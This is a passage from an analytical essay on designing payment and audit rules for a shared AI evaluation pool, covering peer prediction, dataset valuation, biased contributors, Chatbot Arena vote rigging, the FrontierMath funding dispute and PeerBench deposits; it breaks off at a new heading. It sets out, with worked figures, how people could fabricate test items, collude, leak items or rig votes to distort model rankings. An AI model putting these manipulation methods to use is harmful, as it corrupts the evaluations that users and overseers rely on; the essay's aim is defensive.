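Suppose that five evaluators report 71, 72, 72.5, 73 and 76, and that σ is 1.5 times the median distance, or 0.75. They receive about 5, 29, 37, 29 and 0 tokens. The evaluator who reported 76 may have done nothing wrong, because CoEvalChain gives evaluators different parts of a benchmark. In Yang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 96.0% on one part of a coding benchmark and 90.4% on another. An evaluator who gets an unusual result has a reason to move it towards what others are likely to report, as the simulated students did with their grades.

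The design also has no equivalent of Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction. The pool is fixed, so n evaluators receive an average of 100/n tokens each whatever they do. If they all report the model's last published score without running the model, they earn the same and save the cost of running it. (The formula breaks down when more than half the reports are identical, because σ becomes zero.) Locking in scores doesn't prevent this, because evaluators can look up the published score without seeing each other's reports. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning does not prove that honesty is an equilibrium.

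They also simulated collusion, using 100 real scores of one model on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Replacing ten of them with the same inflated score raised the final result from 71.9 to 72.7, enough to overtake a rival model with 72.5. When half the reports were false, the filter meant to remove outliers kept all 50 false reports and only ten honest ones. The confidence interval narrowed as the score moved further from the truth, so the wrong result would have looked unusually precise to a user.

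A commons that spreads test runs among its members could ask them for the result on each item instead of a single score. Members could then no longer just report a published average, and the curator could rerun a random selection of items and compare the results. Results vary somewhat between runs because of chance and hardware, but they are far easier to check than an opinion about whether an answer is harmful.

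## Rewarding whole datasets without a trusted reference

Peer prediction, as described so far, pays for separate verdicts on items that several people have seen. Contributors to a test pool submit hundreds of items, mostly different from one another's. They can invent some, alter others and withhold the best, and the curator may not know how many genuine items they started with. Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2014), in *Buying Private Data without Verification*, extended peer prediction to buying data that nobody can check, but each seller held only one yes-or-no fact, such as whether they had a disease.

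Later designs score a whole dataset by how well it fits or predicts the other contributors' data. If all contributors sample the same population, a contributor who expects the others to be honest should do best by being honest too. Researchers developed these designs for training data and statistical estimates. The figures below for test items come from applying their formulas to the pool of five contributors with 200 items each, with batches compared by how often model A passes their items.

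### Paying for what one dataset predicts about the rest

Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, consider a buyer with a fixed budget and no test data. They assume a known statistical model in which one unknown quantity, θ, explains everything the datasets have in common. Everyone accepts the same starting beliefs p(θ), and the buyer can calculate the updated beliefs p(θ|D) after seeing any dataset D. Payment then works as follows:

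1. The buyer collects dataset Dᵢ from contributor i and pools everyone else's as D₋ᵢ.
2. It calculates the score sᵢ = ln ∫ p(θ|Dᵢ) p(θ|D₋ᵢ)/p(θ) dθ.
3. It pays (B/n) × (sᵢ − L)/(R − L), where B is the budget, n is the number of contributors, and L and R are the lowest and highest possible scores.

The score measures how much more probable the others' data become once the buyer has seen contributor i's data. Its average is the mutual information between the two datasets. Contributor i cannot increase this average by altering their data, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. If the others' data are informative enough, any alteration that would change the buyer's conclusions about θ lowers the expected payment.

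Suppose model A's true pass rate in the test pool is 80%, and the buyer initially considers every pass rate equally likely. An honest batch then scores about 2.04 on average. Withholding half of it lowers the score to 1.74, and submitting every item twice lowers it to 1.96, because the copies make the buyer too confident in a noisy estimate. A batch of invented yes-or-no items with coin-flip answers scores about −32.

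Chen, Shen and Zheng state that when θ is the average of a normal distribution with known variance, the score may detect only replication and withholding. This seems too pessimistic, because the integral shrinks as the two reported averages move apart.

The third step causes more trouble because it measures every score against the worst possible one, about −492 in this example, to keep payments from being negative. The honest batch therefore earns 99.4% of the maximum payment and the invented batch earns 92.6%. If the maximum is $30,000, a contributor who invents the items loses about $2,000 in pay but saves $20,000 of work. Chen, Shen and Zheng acknowledge that someone with no data can submit fake data and still make money.

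Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, also point out that with only two contributors, both get the same score even if one supplied far more information. Their alternative uses Shapley values. The curator sets aside a random part of each contributor's data and values the remaining data by how well it predicts the set-aside data. When calculating a contributor's reward, the curator ignores that contributor's own set-aside data, because the contributor could otherwise make its two parts match.

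Sim and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule if everyone agrees on the statistical model. In their tests with three contributors, honesty earned more than submitting half the data, tripling the data, adding noise or injecting mislabelled synthetic samples. But one contributor's synthetic samples could also reduce the honest contributors' pay, because the curator used some of those samples to judge the honest submissions.

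### Comparing whole distributions

Nobody has a reliable statistical model of exam questions or photographs. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, avoid modelling the data directly by adapting a classical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The curator first turns each data point into one or more numbers, such as a question's length or its coordinates in a language model's internal representation. For each of these features, the contributor's loss is

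Lᵢ = (E[F_Z(T) | Yᵢ, T] − F_Z(T))².

Here Yᵢ is the contributor's submission, T is a random point from the others' data, and Z is the rest of their data. F_Z(T) is the share of Z at or below T, and the first term is the best forecast of that share by someone who treats Yᵢ as genuine. Suppose T is a 40-word question and 60% of the questions in Z are that long or shorter. If the contributor's data lead to a forecast of 55%, the loss is 0.05², or 0.0025. The curator averages the losses over all features and pays more for a lower average.

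The rule already makes the best forecast that genuine data allow, so a contributor can't improve it by altering the data. Honesty is therefore an exact equilibrium. The design also has a "more is better" property, meaning that the expected loss falls strictly as a contributor submits more genuine data, provided the extra data can still change the forecast. With |X| genuine points from the contributor and |Z| comparison points, the average honest loss is at most ¼(1/|X| + 1/|Z|).

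The forecast still requires a prior over possible distributions. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues therefore offer a simpler version that replaces it with the actual share at or below T in the contributor's submission, topped up with some of the others' data, W. They prove that no lie can reduce the expected loss by more than

ε = ¼(1/(|X| + |W|) + 1/|Z|),

which is about 0.001 in the test pool. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. An honest contributor's average loss is itself never more than ε, and no loss can be below zero, so the theorem would hold even if some lie eliminated the loss entirely. The case for the simpler version therefore depends on experiments.

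In one of these, a contributor with 500 genuine sentences from SQuAD, a collection of questions about articles, added 500 imitations written by a small language model. The contributor's loss rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. With 2,500 of each, the loss rose from 0.00003 to 0.0005. Adding generated images to 1,000 flower photographs raised the loss from 0.0002 to 0.0032.

Three standard statistical comparisons also caught these fakes. But in a simulation with yes-or-no data, each of them rewarded at least one type of fabrication that the exact version of the new rule penalised. The language model that wrote the fake sentences had only 1 billion parameters, and the fabricator did not tailor them to the features. A contributor with a current model would probably be harder to catch.

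### Penalising distance from the others' average

The difference between two averages was one of the comparisons that failed in that simulation, but it works in theory for normally distributed data. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) builds a market on it. Buyers want to know the average of a normal distribution with known variance σ², and contributors can collect samples at a known cost. The design aims to deter contributors from collecting too few samples, or none, and making up the rest.

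The broker asks contributor i for Nᵢ samples at a cost of cᵢ each. It then deducts

(cᵢNᵢ²/σ²) × (difference between the reported averages)²

from the payment, and adds back the average deduction for an honest contributor. Suppose the contributor collects only n samples and pads the dataset to size Nᵢ without changing its average. This saves cᵢ(Nᵢ − n), but the average is now noisier and the expected deduction rises by more than the saving. The net loss is cᵢ(Nᵢ − n)²/n, which is zero only if the contributor does all the work.

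In the test pool, each contributor writes 200 items at $100 each, and the curator compares model A's pass rate on them with its pass rate on the other 800. With σ² = 0.16, the multiplier is $25 million, so a difference of 10 points costs $250,000. Compared with honest work, the expected results are:

| What the contributor does | Work saved | Change in deduction | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 100 items and lightly rewords each one | $10,000 | +$20,000 | −$10,000 |
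| Invents 200 items with coin-flip answers | $20,000 | +$2.26 million | −$2.24 million |
| Invents 160 trivial items and 40 with wrong answers | $20,000 | −$20,000 | $40,000 |

The last contributor profits because model A passes exactly 80% of its worthless items. The contributor would still profit with any pass rate within four points of the truth. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy rule this out in their proof by judging each strategy by its worst result over all possible averages, as if contributors knew nothing about the average. In a test pool, contributors could estimate it from the model's published scores.

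Honest contributors' payments also depend heavily on luck. The deduction has a standard deviation of about $35,000, nearly twice the cost of the work, and payments can be negative. The paper's own design needs only one sample from a second contributor to check the first, but using so few would make payments vary much more. If the curator compared 200 honest items with a single item from someone else, the fixed refund would be about $4 million, and the deduction would be about $1 million when model A passed that item and $16 million when it failed.

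Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy also prove that no payment rule can both make honesty a dominant strategy and get anyone to collect data. If a contributor's peers all submit fabricated data, the contributor has no real data to match.

### Scores that reward information over imitation

When a buyer does have test data, contributors can choose data that merely resemble it. *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calls a curation method strategic if the curated dataset contains no information about the true model parameters θ beyond what the original dataset D contained. Formally, θ → D → f(A, D) is a Markov chain, where f is the method and A is any additional information it uses.

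Discarding images until the background colours match those in the test is strategic, but removing mislabelled images with the help of outside knowledge is not. The definition is broad enough to cover removing duplicates by looking only at D, which can be useful.

To score a curated dataset D̂ against test data T, the buyer trains one model on D̂, one on T and one on both, then calculates

ln [p(η|D̂) p(η|T) / (p(η) p(η|D̂, T))],

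where η is any fixed setting of the model's parameters. This is the same quantity as Chen, Shen and Zheng's score, but it avoids the integral. Averaged over many pairs of datasets, it estimates their mutual information, which strategic curation can't increase.

Chen, Qi and colleagues compared the score with ordinary test accuracy on three sets of images, using training sets of 80 to 480 images. They either removed mislabelled images or discarded the same number to match an irrelevant feature of the test, such as colour or artistic style. The changes were:

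| Image set | Score, errors removed | Score, matched to test | Accuracy, errors removed | Accuracy, matched to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | +13.59 | −13.96 | +0.31% | +0.54% |
| Corrupted CIFAR | +1.53 | −4.68 | +7.29% | +0.82% |
| Stylized ImageNet | +20.95 | −2.75 | +2.74% | +1.00% |

Accuracy rose in every case, so a buyer who paid for accuracy would have rewarded the imitation.

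In another experiment, Chen, Qi and colleagues chose sets of 5,000 examples to train a model to predict which of two answers people prefer. A deliberately repetitive set gave the best accuracy on test data from the same source, 92.61% compared with 92.16% for a diverse set. It gave the worst accuracy on preferences from Reddit, 57.12% compared with 57.60%, and had the lower score, 25.8 compared with 41.0. The theory predicts this pattern, but a half-point difference on Reddit is weak evidence.

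The method can fail when datasets are too small to train a useful model, or so large that samples drawn from them overlap. A commons also has no trusted test data to use as T. It could use the other contributors' items instead, but that would again reward agreement with them.

### When honest novelty looks like fabrication

A good test set includes rare hazards and minority languages, so its contributors should not all sample the same population. Suppose the fifth contributor writes 200 sound items in a language that nobody else covers, and model A passes 60% of them. This batch may be the most useful one in the pool, but Chen, Shen and Zheng's score for it is about −14, and the marketplace rule increases the expected deduction by about $1 million. Under the same rules, the worthless invented batch of trivial and wrongly answered items scores 2.4, higher than ordinary honest work, and earns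 its author an extra $40,000.

Comparing the text of the items instead of the results wouldn't help, because the Cramér–von Mises rule would immediately detect unfamiliar language but miss wrong answer keys attached to ordinary-looking questions. Xu and colleagues value data by their resemblance to a mixture of everyone's data, and they leave more general differences between sellers to future work. If a commons used any of these rules across the whole pool, contributors would have good reason to stick to familiar topics and average difficulty.

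The curator can reduce the problem by stratifying, or comparing items only with others on the same topic or in the same language. In Chen, Shen and Zheng's model, this means giving each language its own unrelated pass rate. The batch in the new language then scores zero, because it provides no information about anyone else's items. The curator no longer mistakes it for a fabrication but still has no evidence that it is genuine. If two contributors each wrote 100 items in that language, both would score about 1.25 on average.

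Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, study this situation for contributors who want to estimate several averages and have different costs for each. Their design gives some of the work to contributors with higher costs, because if the lowest-cost contributor collected all the data for an average, there would be too little other data to check it against. With m contributors, the total of estimation errors and collection costs is at most √m times what it could be if everyone were honest and nobody lost by joining, or about 2.2 times for five contributors.

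One design, which builds on *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023), uses no money. It adds noise to the results a contributor gets back, and adds more if the contributor's data differ from the others'. A commons could do the same to members who want precise scores. But an honest member whose data differed by chance would then receive less reliable safety results, which seems a poor tradeoff if that member is a regulator.

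Stratifying also leaves less evidence for each comparison. If the pool covers 20 topics equally, each contributor has only ten items on each. The difference between an honest contributor's pass rate and the others' on one topic would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the curator would miss many fabrications. Agreement within a topic can also be misleading, because two contributors who get their questions from the same textbook or language model will share its mistakes. These shared mistakes violate Chen, Shen and Zheng's assumption that θ explains everything the datasets have in common.

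It is therefore better to pay for coverage separately. Romanou and colleagues do this in INCLUDE-2.0, the multilingual test described earlier, by paying a diversity bonus for the number of subjects covered, whether or not the questions resemble anyone else's. A commons could announce a larger fee for each gap it wants filled and pay it once experts have checked a random sample of the batch. If half of 200 items were bad, checking ten would almost certainly turn up at least one. If only a tenth were bad, the chance would be about two in three.

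The curator could then rely on agreement between contributors for well-covered topics and save the experts' time for the others. It should also assign items to topics itself, because a contributor could otherwise label a fabricated batch as a new topic to avoid comparison.

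## Contributors who want a particular model to score well

The payment rules so far assume that contributors care only about their pay and the work of earning it. A contributor may also care about the scores, because it is a developer, owns shares in one, or has taken a bribe. Honesty then pays only if

E[pay if honest] − E[pay if not] > E[V if not] − E[V if honest],

where V is what the published scores are worth to the contributor. The expected loss of pay has to exceed the expected gain from the changed scores, plus the cost of any work that cheating saves.

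In the pool of five contributors with 200 items each, suppose finishing ahead of model B is worth $1 million to the maker of model A. With honest items, A finishes ahead by luck in about 4% of pools. If one contributor leaks its items to A's maker and A learns them all, A's expected score rises from 80% to 84%, past B's 83%, and A finishes ahead about 73% of the time, so the leak is worth about $690,000 to A's maker. If the contributor was paid $20,000 for its batch, the threat of losing the whole fee would not deter the contributor from leaking.

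Most of the rules would not reduce the contributor's pay, because the leaked items are genuine, correct and original. The marketplace rule of Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy might reduce it, since it deducts money when a model's pass rate on one batch differs from its pass rate on the others. A would pass every leaked item and 80% of the rest, which raises the expected deduction by about $980,000. But the curator could collect that much only from a contributor who had put down a large deposit. The deduction also depends on what items cost to write, not on the value of first place, so the leak would be profitable again if first place were worth $2 million.

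### Sound items that suit one model

A contributor can also help A without leaking anything. If A passes all 200 of the contributor's items and B passes none, A scores 84% and B 66.4%, which moves the gap by about 20 points. Any curator would question such a batch, but a less obvious method also puts A ahead. The contributor writes 240 honest items, runs both models on them, and discards the 40 that only B passes. If the models' results are independent, A leads by about 16 points on the remaining 200 items and by 0.9 points on the whole pool. Every remaining item is sound, and at $100 an item the extra writing costs $4,000. If the models' results had a correlation of 0.5, fewer items would be passed by only one model, and the contributor would have to write about 400 for A to tie with B on the whole pool.

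PeerBench, the prototype shared test, scores only models released before the round's items are written. Wohnig and colleagues intend this rule to prevent contamination, and it does stop a developer from training on leaked items. But a contributor can still run the finished models on its candidate items and submit those that favor a particular model. To detect this selection, Wohnig and colleagues rely on comparing validators' scores. In the example, the gap between A and B on the selected batch differs from the gap on the other 800 items by 19 points, more than four standard errors, so the curator would notice. But an honest contributor who covered an unfamiliar topic could produce the same discrepancy.

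The contributor could also mark as correct a wrong answer that its favoured model gives. Reviewers would have to catch this, but they missed many accidental errors in Humanity's Last Exam. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports 16 wrong or physically impossible answers among 99 of the exam's physics questions.

### Selecting items that named models fail

Task selection can favour a model even if nobody intends it. Wohnig and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which two equally good models each solve half of all tasks. A test made only of tasks that the first solves and the second fails would make the first look far better. Their real example is the filtering of Humanity's Last Exam against five chosen models, mentioned earlier.

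How much this hurts the chosen models depends on why they failed. Suppose that half of the candidate questions are easy, so that a model of a certain ability has a 90% chance of passing each one, and half are hard, so that it has a 10% chance. If the organisers keep only questions that one such model has failed, nine in ten of the remaining questions are hard, and a new model of equal ability will pass 18% of them on average. Real models fall between two extremes. If the first model failed through bad luck in a single run, it will also average 18% when it runs again and the comparison is fair, but if it failed because of lasting gaps in its knowledge, it will score zero.

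In the test's defence, people now use it mostly to compare models that its organisers did not filter against. *XYEval* (2026) reports scores of 43.6% to 51.8% for five recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. None of these models existed when the organisers chose the questions, so the filtering did not directly handicap them. They could still inherit some disadvantage from earlier models, since related models tend to share weaknesses, as the GPT-3 family did on TruthfulQA. Four of the five scores are within about three points of one another, so a small disadvantage could change the models' order.

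*TruthfulQA* (2021) reports separate scores for its 437 filtered and 380 unfiltered questions. An evaluation commons would need a similar split even if only one contributor filtered its items. If the fifth contributor kept only items that model B had failed, and B failed them again, model A would lead by about five points, even if the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5.

### Ratings that ignore copies

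A contributor who finds a few items that hurt a rival can submit them many times. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using 17 models and the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, with Gemini 1.5 Pro judging which of two models had answered better. Evaluators usually combine such judgements into Elo ratings, a method from chess that reflects each model's average success against the others. When Liu and colleagues added 250 copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro itself did badly, it fell well down the Elo ranking. Under their "equilibrium ratings", it stayed first even with 500 copies.

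Equilibrium ratings treat the evaluation as a game. One player chooses a prompt, and two others, the "king" and the "rebel", each choose a model to answer it. The king scores when its model's answer is preferred, and the rebel scores when the king loses. The prompt player does best when one answer is clearly better than the other. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching to that model at an equilibrium of this game.

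Rock-paper-scissors shows why copies don't change equilibrium ratings. If a second "rock" is added, paper's average result against the whole list rises from 0 to +0.25, because it beats both rocks, and scissors' falls to −0.25. But at equilibrium, players still choose one of the two rocks a third of the time, so every option keeps a rating of zero.

A game with three players can have many equilibria, and duplicating an option can change which one the standard methods choose. These methods start by spreading weight as evenly as possible across the options, so if one prompt appears nine times and another appears once, the first starts with 90% of the weight. Liu and colleagues replaced the usual measure of evenness with one that treats identical options as a single option, so each of the two prompts starts with half.

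Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid having to choose an equilibrium. Let σ be a probability distribution over combinations of choices a, and let G(a) be a player's payoff. The gain from always playing m instead of following σ is

δ(m) = Σ σ(a) [G(m, the others' choices in a) − G(a)].

The ratings come from repeating three steps:

1. Find the σ that makes the largest δ, over all players' options, as small as possible.
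2. Give the options that reach this maximum that value as their rating, and fix it.
3. Return to the first step with the remaining options, until every option has a rating.

An exact copy always has the same δ as the original, so adding it leaves every rating unchanged.

Both guarantees cover only exact copies. Liu and colleagues also tried up to 1,000 near-copies, whose payoffs differed from the originals by at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The equilibrium rankings changed gradually, while the Elo rankings changed much more. But a reworded question would often change a model's results by more than that 0.01. The experiment used Gemini 1.5 Pro both as the judge and as the main target, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers.

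Equilibrium ratings are a poor defence against original items that suit one model. Liu and colleagues found that the ratings depend heavily on a small set of prompts that separate the leading models. A biased contributor writes such prompts, and a single one could count for more than in a plain average.

### Rigged votes

Voters in public arenas, where anyone can choose between two anonymous models, are an extreme case of contributors with unknown interests. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker who recognises a model's answers and votes selectively for or against it can significantly change the order of the best models on Chatbot Arena. They say defences are feasible and that they were working on them with the site's team.

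Small margins between models make it easier to raise a favored model's rank. Hays and colleagues note that the first-ranked model beat the 20th in only 58% of their matches. That is a gap of about 56 Elo points, or about three points per place if the models are evenly spaced. A middling model with 10,000 votes would then need only about 90 extra wins to gain one place.

If the site pairs 100 models at random, each appears in 2% of matches, so an attacker who votes only when the favoured model appears would need about 4,500 matches to cast 90 votes. But Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that the site estimates all the ratings together, so a vote between two rivals can also change the favoured model's ranking. Their attack therefore identifies both models in every match and uses every vote. They tested it on past votes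 to avoid corrupting the real ranking.

A commons that relies on people to grade answers faces the same threat, because graders can recognise a model's style even when its name is removed. But its organisers know who the graders are, and can decide which answers each one sees and how many they grade.

### FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute about a developer's access to a test concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. It has the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned holdout of 50. Epoch can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

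The public learned of OpenAI's support only in December, around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 25% on the test. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians did not know about OpenAI's role, though they had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules against leaks. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that not telling them was a mistake. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming its funder until about the time of o3's launch, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor doubted that anyone could check even a written promise.

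Other critics worried less about training than about selection, because a company that holds the test can run it on many experimental models and keep the designs that score best. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had finished the holdout.

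Epoch has since reported results on both parts of the test in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems. The table shows the share that OpenAI's models solved:

| Model and problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (best of two runs) | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
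| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, the models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen, the opposite of what contamination would produce. Epoch found no evidence of overfitting by GPT-5.2 Pro. But the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide some advantage on the others. Testing another company's models on both groups would show whether the held-out problems are easier.

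In Tiers 1–3 the difference is in the opposite direction. Epoch says this difference isn't statistically significant, but with only 53 held-out problems, the standard error is about 7.5 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a five-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage. OpenAI also has the text of all 290 problems in these tiers, so the comparison can measure only the benefit of having the solutions.

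None of this shows that OpenAI misused its access, but exclusive access gives competitors a reason to distrust the scores. Secrecy about the sponsor may also drive contributors away. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still carries a notice about OpenAI's funding and access. It also reports that a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A commons that needs developers' money could take it from several developers on equal terms, give none of them the items, and tell contributors who is paying before they start work.

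### Limiting one contributor's influence

The curator can make manipulation less valuable by limiting each contributor's effect on the result, most simply by capping their share of the items. A contributor who supplies a fifth of the pool can move the gap between two models by about 20 points, and one who supplies a tenth can move it by about 10. If a contributor uses the quieter attack of discarding items that only B passes, B still keeps its lead on average when there are at least seven equal contributors. But a cap gives contributors a reason to pose as several organisations.

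Recusal means that the curator leaves out a contributor's items when comparing a model in which that contributor has a stake. Dropping one batch of 200 items raises the standard error of the gap between A and B from 1.7 points to 1.9. If the makers of A and B are both contributors, dropping both batches raises it to 2.2. The rule works only if contributors disclose their interests. Because each comparison then uses different items, the results can be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

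A third defence needs no knowledge of who has a stake. The curator calculates the gap between A and B separately for each contributor's items and publishes the median of the five results. A compromise is to discard the highest and lowest results and average the other three. If the sources are alike, the average effects, in points, are:

| Method | Standard error if all are honest | Largest shift by one contributor | Largest shift by two |
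|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 1.7 | 21 | 41 |
| Average of the middle three | 1.8 | 1.3 | 35 |
| Median | 2.1 | 1.2 | 3.3 |

The middle three are the better choice against one dishonest contributor, since they protect almost as well as the median and lose less precision. Only the median gives reasonable protection against two contributors who collude, and even with it, those two can erase B's three-point lead.

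Under the median, a contributor who leaks its items raises A's chance of finishing first from about 7% to 21%. If first place is worth $1 million, the leak is worth about $140,000 instead of $690,000. The $140,000 is still seven times the contributor's fee, so the curator needs other penalties too.

The curator can also check how much a ranking depends on any one contributor by removing each contributor's items in turn and recalculating the ranking. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* applies similar checks to arenas, by dropping, adding or reversing votes and by removing models. If a model is ahead only when one contributor's items are included, the curator should have experts examine those items before publishing the result.

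The median works badly when contributors cover different subjects. Suppose four of them find A and B equally safe, while the fifth tests a language in which B often gives dangerous answers. The median gap is zero, so the published result would not show the most important finding. The curator can avoid this by asking every contributor for 40 items on each of five topics, taking the median within each topic and averaging the five medians. The standard error stays at about 2.1 points. But each median now comes from small, noisy samples, and one contributor could shift the overall result by about 2.6 points, which is nearly all of B's lead, instead of 1.2.

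## Commitments, deposits, audits and sealed execution

Losing a $20,000 fee is too weak a penalty to deter a leak, so the curator needs a larger sum it can confiscate, and evidence of cheating. PeerBench, the prototype shared test, has rules for both.

### One round of PeerBench

A round lasts about a month. As Wohnig and colleagues describe it, a contributor first proves its identity, for instance with an institutional email address, and puts down a deposit. It then gets a key for signing whatever it publishes and two reputation scores, one for its items and one for its reviews of others' items. The identity check makes false names harder to use, but an organisation with 500 employees could still use their 500 institutional addresses to register as separate contributors.

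The contributor then writes its items and scoring rules and publishes a hash commitment for each. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code under a modern hash function. Publishing the code therefore fixes the item without revealing it. The contributor should add a long random number to the file before hashing it, because otherwise outsiders could guess short contents and check their guesses against the published code. For example, an answer key for ten four-option questions has only about a million possible versions, which a laptop can hash in seconds.

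The commitment stops a contributor from rewriting or dropping items after the official run, but not from discarding items beforehand to favour one model.

Next the contributor sends its items to each model, grades the answers and publishes commitments to the answers too, so that it can't alter the log later. The questions pass through the developer's servers in plain text. PeerBench limits the harm from this exposure by scoring only models older than the items and never reusing an item in another round. But the round doesn't prove which model answered. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that a company may swap versions between the test and the public release, because the version that customers like best may not be the one that does best in an audit.

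A public source of random numbers then selects some of the items, and the contributor must reveal them along with the models' answers. Since nobody can predict the selection, a contributor can't confine its bad items to the part that stays hidden. Other contributors check the revealed files against the hashes and rerun the items. A file that doesn't match its hash proves tampering, but a different score on the second run is only grounds for an investigation, because models' answers vary from run to run.

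At the end of the round, contributors publish all items and logs and retire the items for good. They rate one another's test sets for originality, agreement and compliance with the rules, and these ratings determine how much each set counts in the models' final scores. The ratings also change the contributors' reputations. Anyone whose reputation falls below a threshold has to leave and forfeits the deposit.

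### What the design leaves unsolved

Wohnig and colleagues leave a collusion-resistant scoring system to future work. In the current design, a reviewer's reputation depends on how close their ratings are to the final ratings, which are averages of the reviewers' own ratings. This has the same weakness as paying for closeness to the median. Suppose ten members with equal reputations each submit a set that deserves 8 out of 10, and each reviews the other nine. If four collude, giving one another 10 and everyone else 4, their share of the weight in the final scores rises from 40% to 48%. If six collude, their ratings are also closer to the average than the honest members' ratings, so the honest members lose reputation and may eventually lose their deposits.

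Retiring every item is also expensive. The pool of five contributors with 200 items each would have to spend $100,000 a month on replacements. Wohnig and colleagues suggest opening only some of the items after each round. Retiring a quarter each time would cut the cost to $25,000 a month, but each item would pass through the developers' servers in four rounds instead of one.

A third problem is that a model released just after the members start writing items has to wait for the next round, and then takes a different test. Because the two rounds share no items, the curator can't use anchors to link them and has to rerun some of the old models. Wohnig and colleagues would prefer to score models as they appear, leaving out any items already revealed.

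### How large a deposit has to be

Wohnig and colleagues don't set a size for the deposit, but simple arithmetic gives a minimum. Suppose cheating brings a gain G, which the cheat keeps either way, and the curator catches the cheat with probability q and takes the deposit D. Cheating doesn't pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

qD ≥ G, so D ≥ G/q.

With a gain of $100,000 and a 10% chance of detection, the deposit must be at least $1 million. If the curator catches the cheat early enough to cancel the gain, the condition becomes D ≥ (1 − q)G/q, which lowers the minimum to $900,000. Anything else the contributor would lose if caught also counts towards D, including future fees, reputation, or a fee the curator withholds until the items are retired.

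For a bribed contributor, G has to include the developer's gain, because the developer can promise to refund a lost deposit. The leak to model A's maker is worth about $690,000 when the curator averages all the items and $140,000 when it publishes the median of the contributors' results. At a 10% chance of detection, the deposits would have to be $6.9 million and $1.4 million, respectively. Switching to the median costs almost nothing by comparison. The curator could also take a deposit from each developer, so that the developer has something to lose.

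Mistaken penalties make matters worse. If an honest contributor loses its deposit with probability f, honesty pays only if

D ≥ G/(q − f).

If f is 1%, the minimum in the first example rises to $1.11 million, and an honest contributor would lose about $11,000 a round on average, more than half of its $20,000 fee.

Deposits of this size would keep out many of the contributors that a commons most needs. At 8% interest, tying up $1 million for a month costs about $6,700, and a university group or a charity that works in a neglected language probably couldn't raise the $1 million. A large AI company could raise it easily and has more to gain from a false ranking. The same tradeoff arises in data markets that require deposits in their own tokens. An insurer or public funder could guarantee a poor contributor's deposit, but the contributor would then have less to lose. If each contributor had access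 only to its own items, it could leak less and would need a smaller deposit. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would also reduce the $1 million deposit to $200,000.

### What a random reveal catches

Suppose 20 of a contributor's 200 items are corrupt, and the curator reveals 20 at random. The chance that at least one corrupt item is among them is

1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × … × 161/181) ≈ 89%.

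But reviewers still have to recognise the fault. A garbled question is easy to spot, but a plausible wrong answer in research-level chemistry may get past several experts. The next table gives the deposit needed to deter a gain of $100,000, assuming that reviewers spot each revealed corrupt item with a fixed probability.

| Chance of recognising a corrupt item | Chance of catching the contributor | Deposit needed |
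|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89% | $112,000 |
| 50% | 65% | $154,000 |
| 10% | 18% | $547,000 |
| 0% | 0% | No deposit is enough |

Revealing 50 items instead of 20 would raise the 65% to about 94%. In PeerBench this would only take more of the reviewers' time, since all the items retire anyway. A commons that reuses items would have to either retire a quarter of the batch or show those items in confidence to reviewers, who could leak them.

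Leaked items belong in the bottom row because the curator can't tell from the text of a sound item who else has read it. A deposit can deter leaks only if the curator has some other way to detect them.

### Tracing a leak

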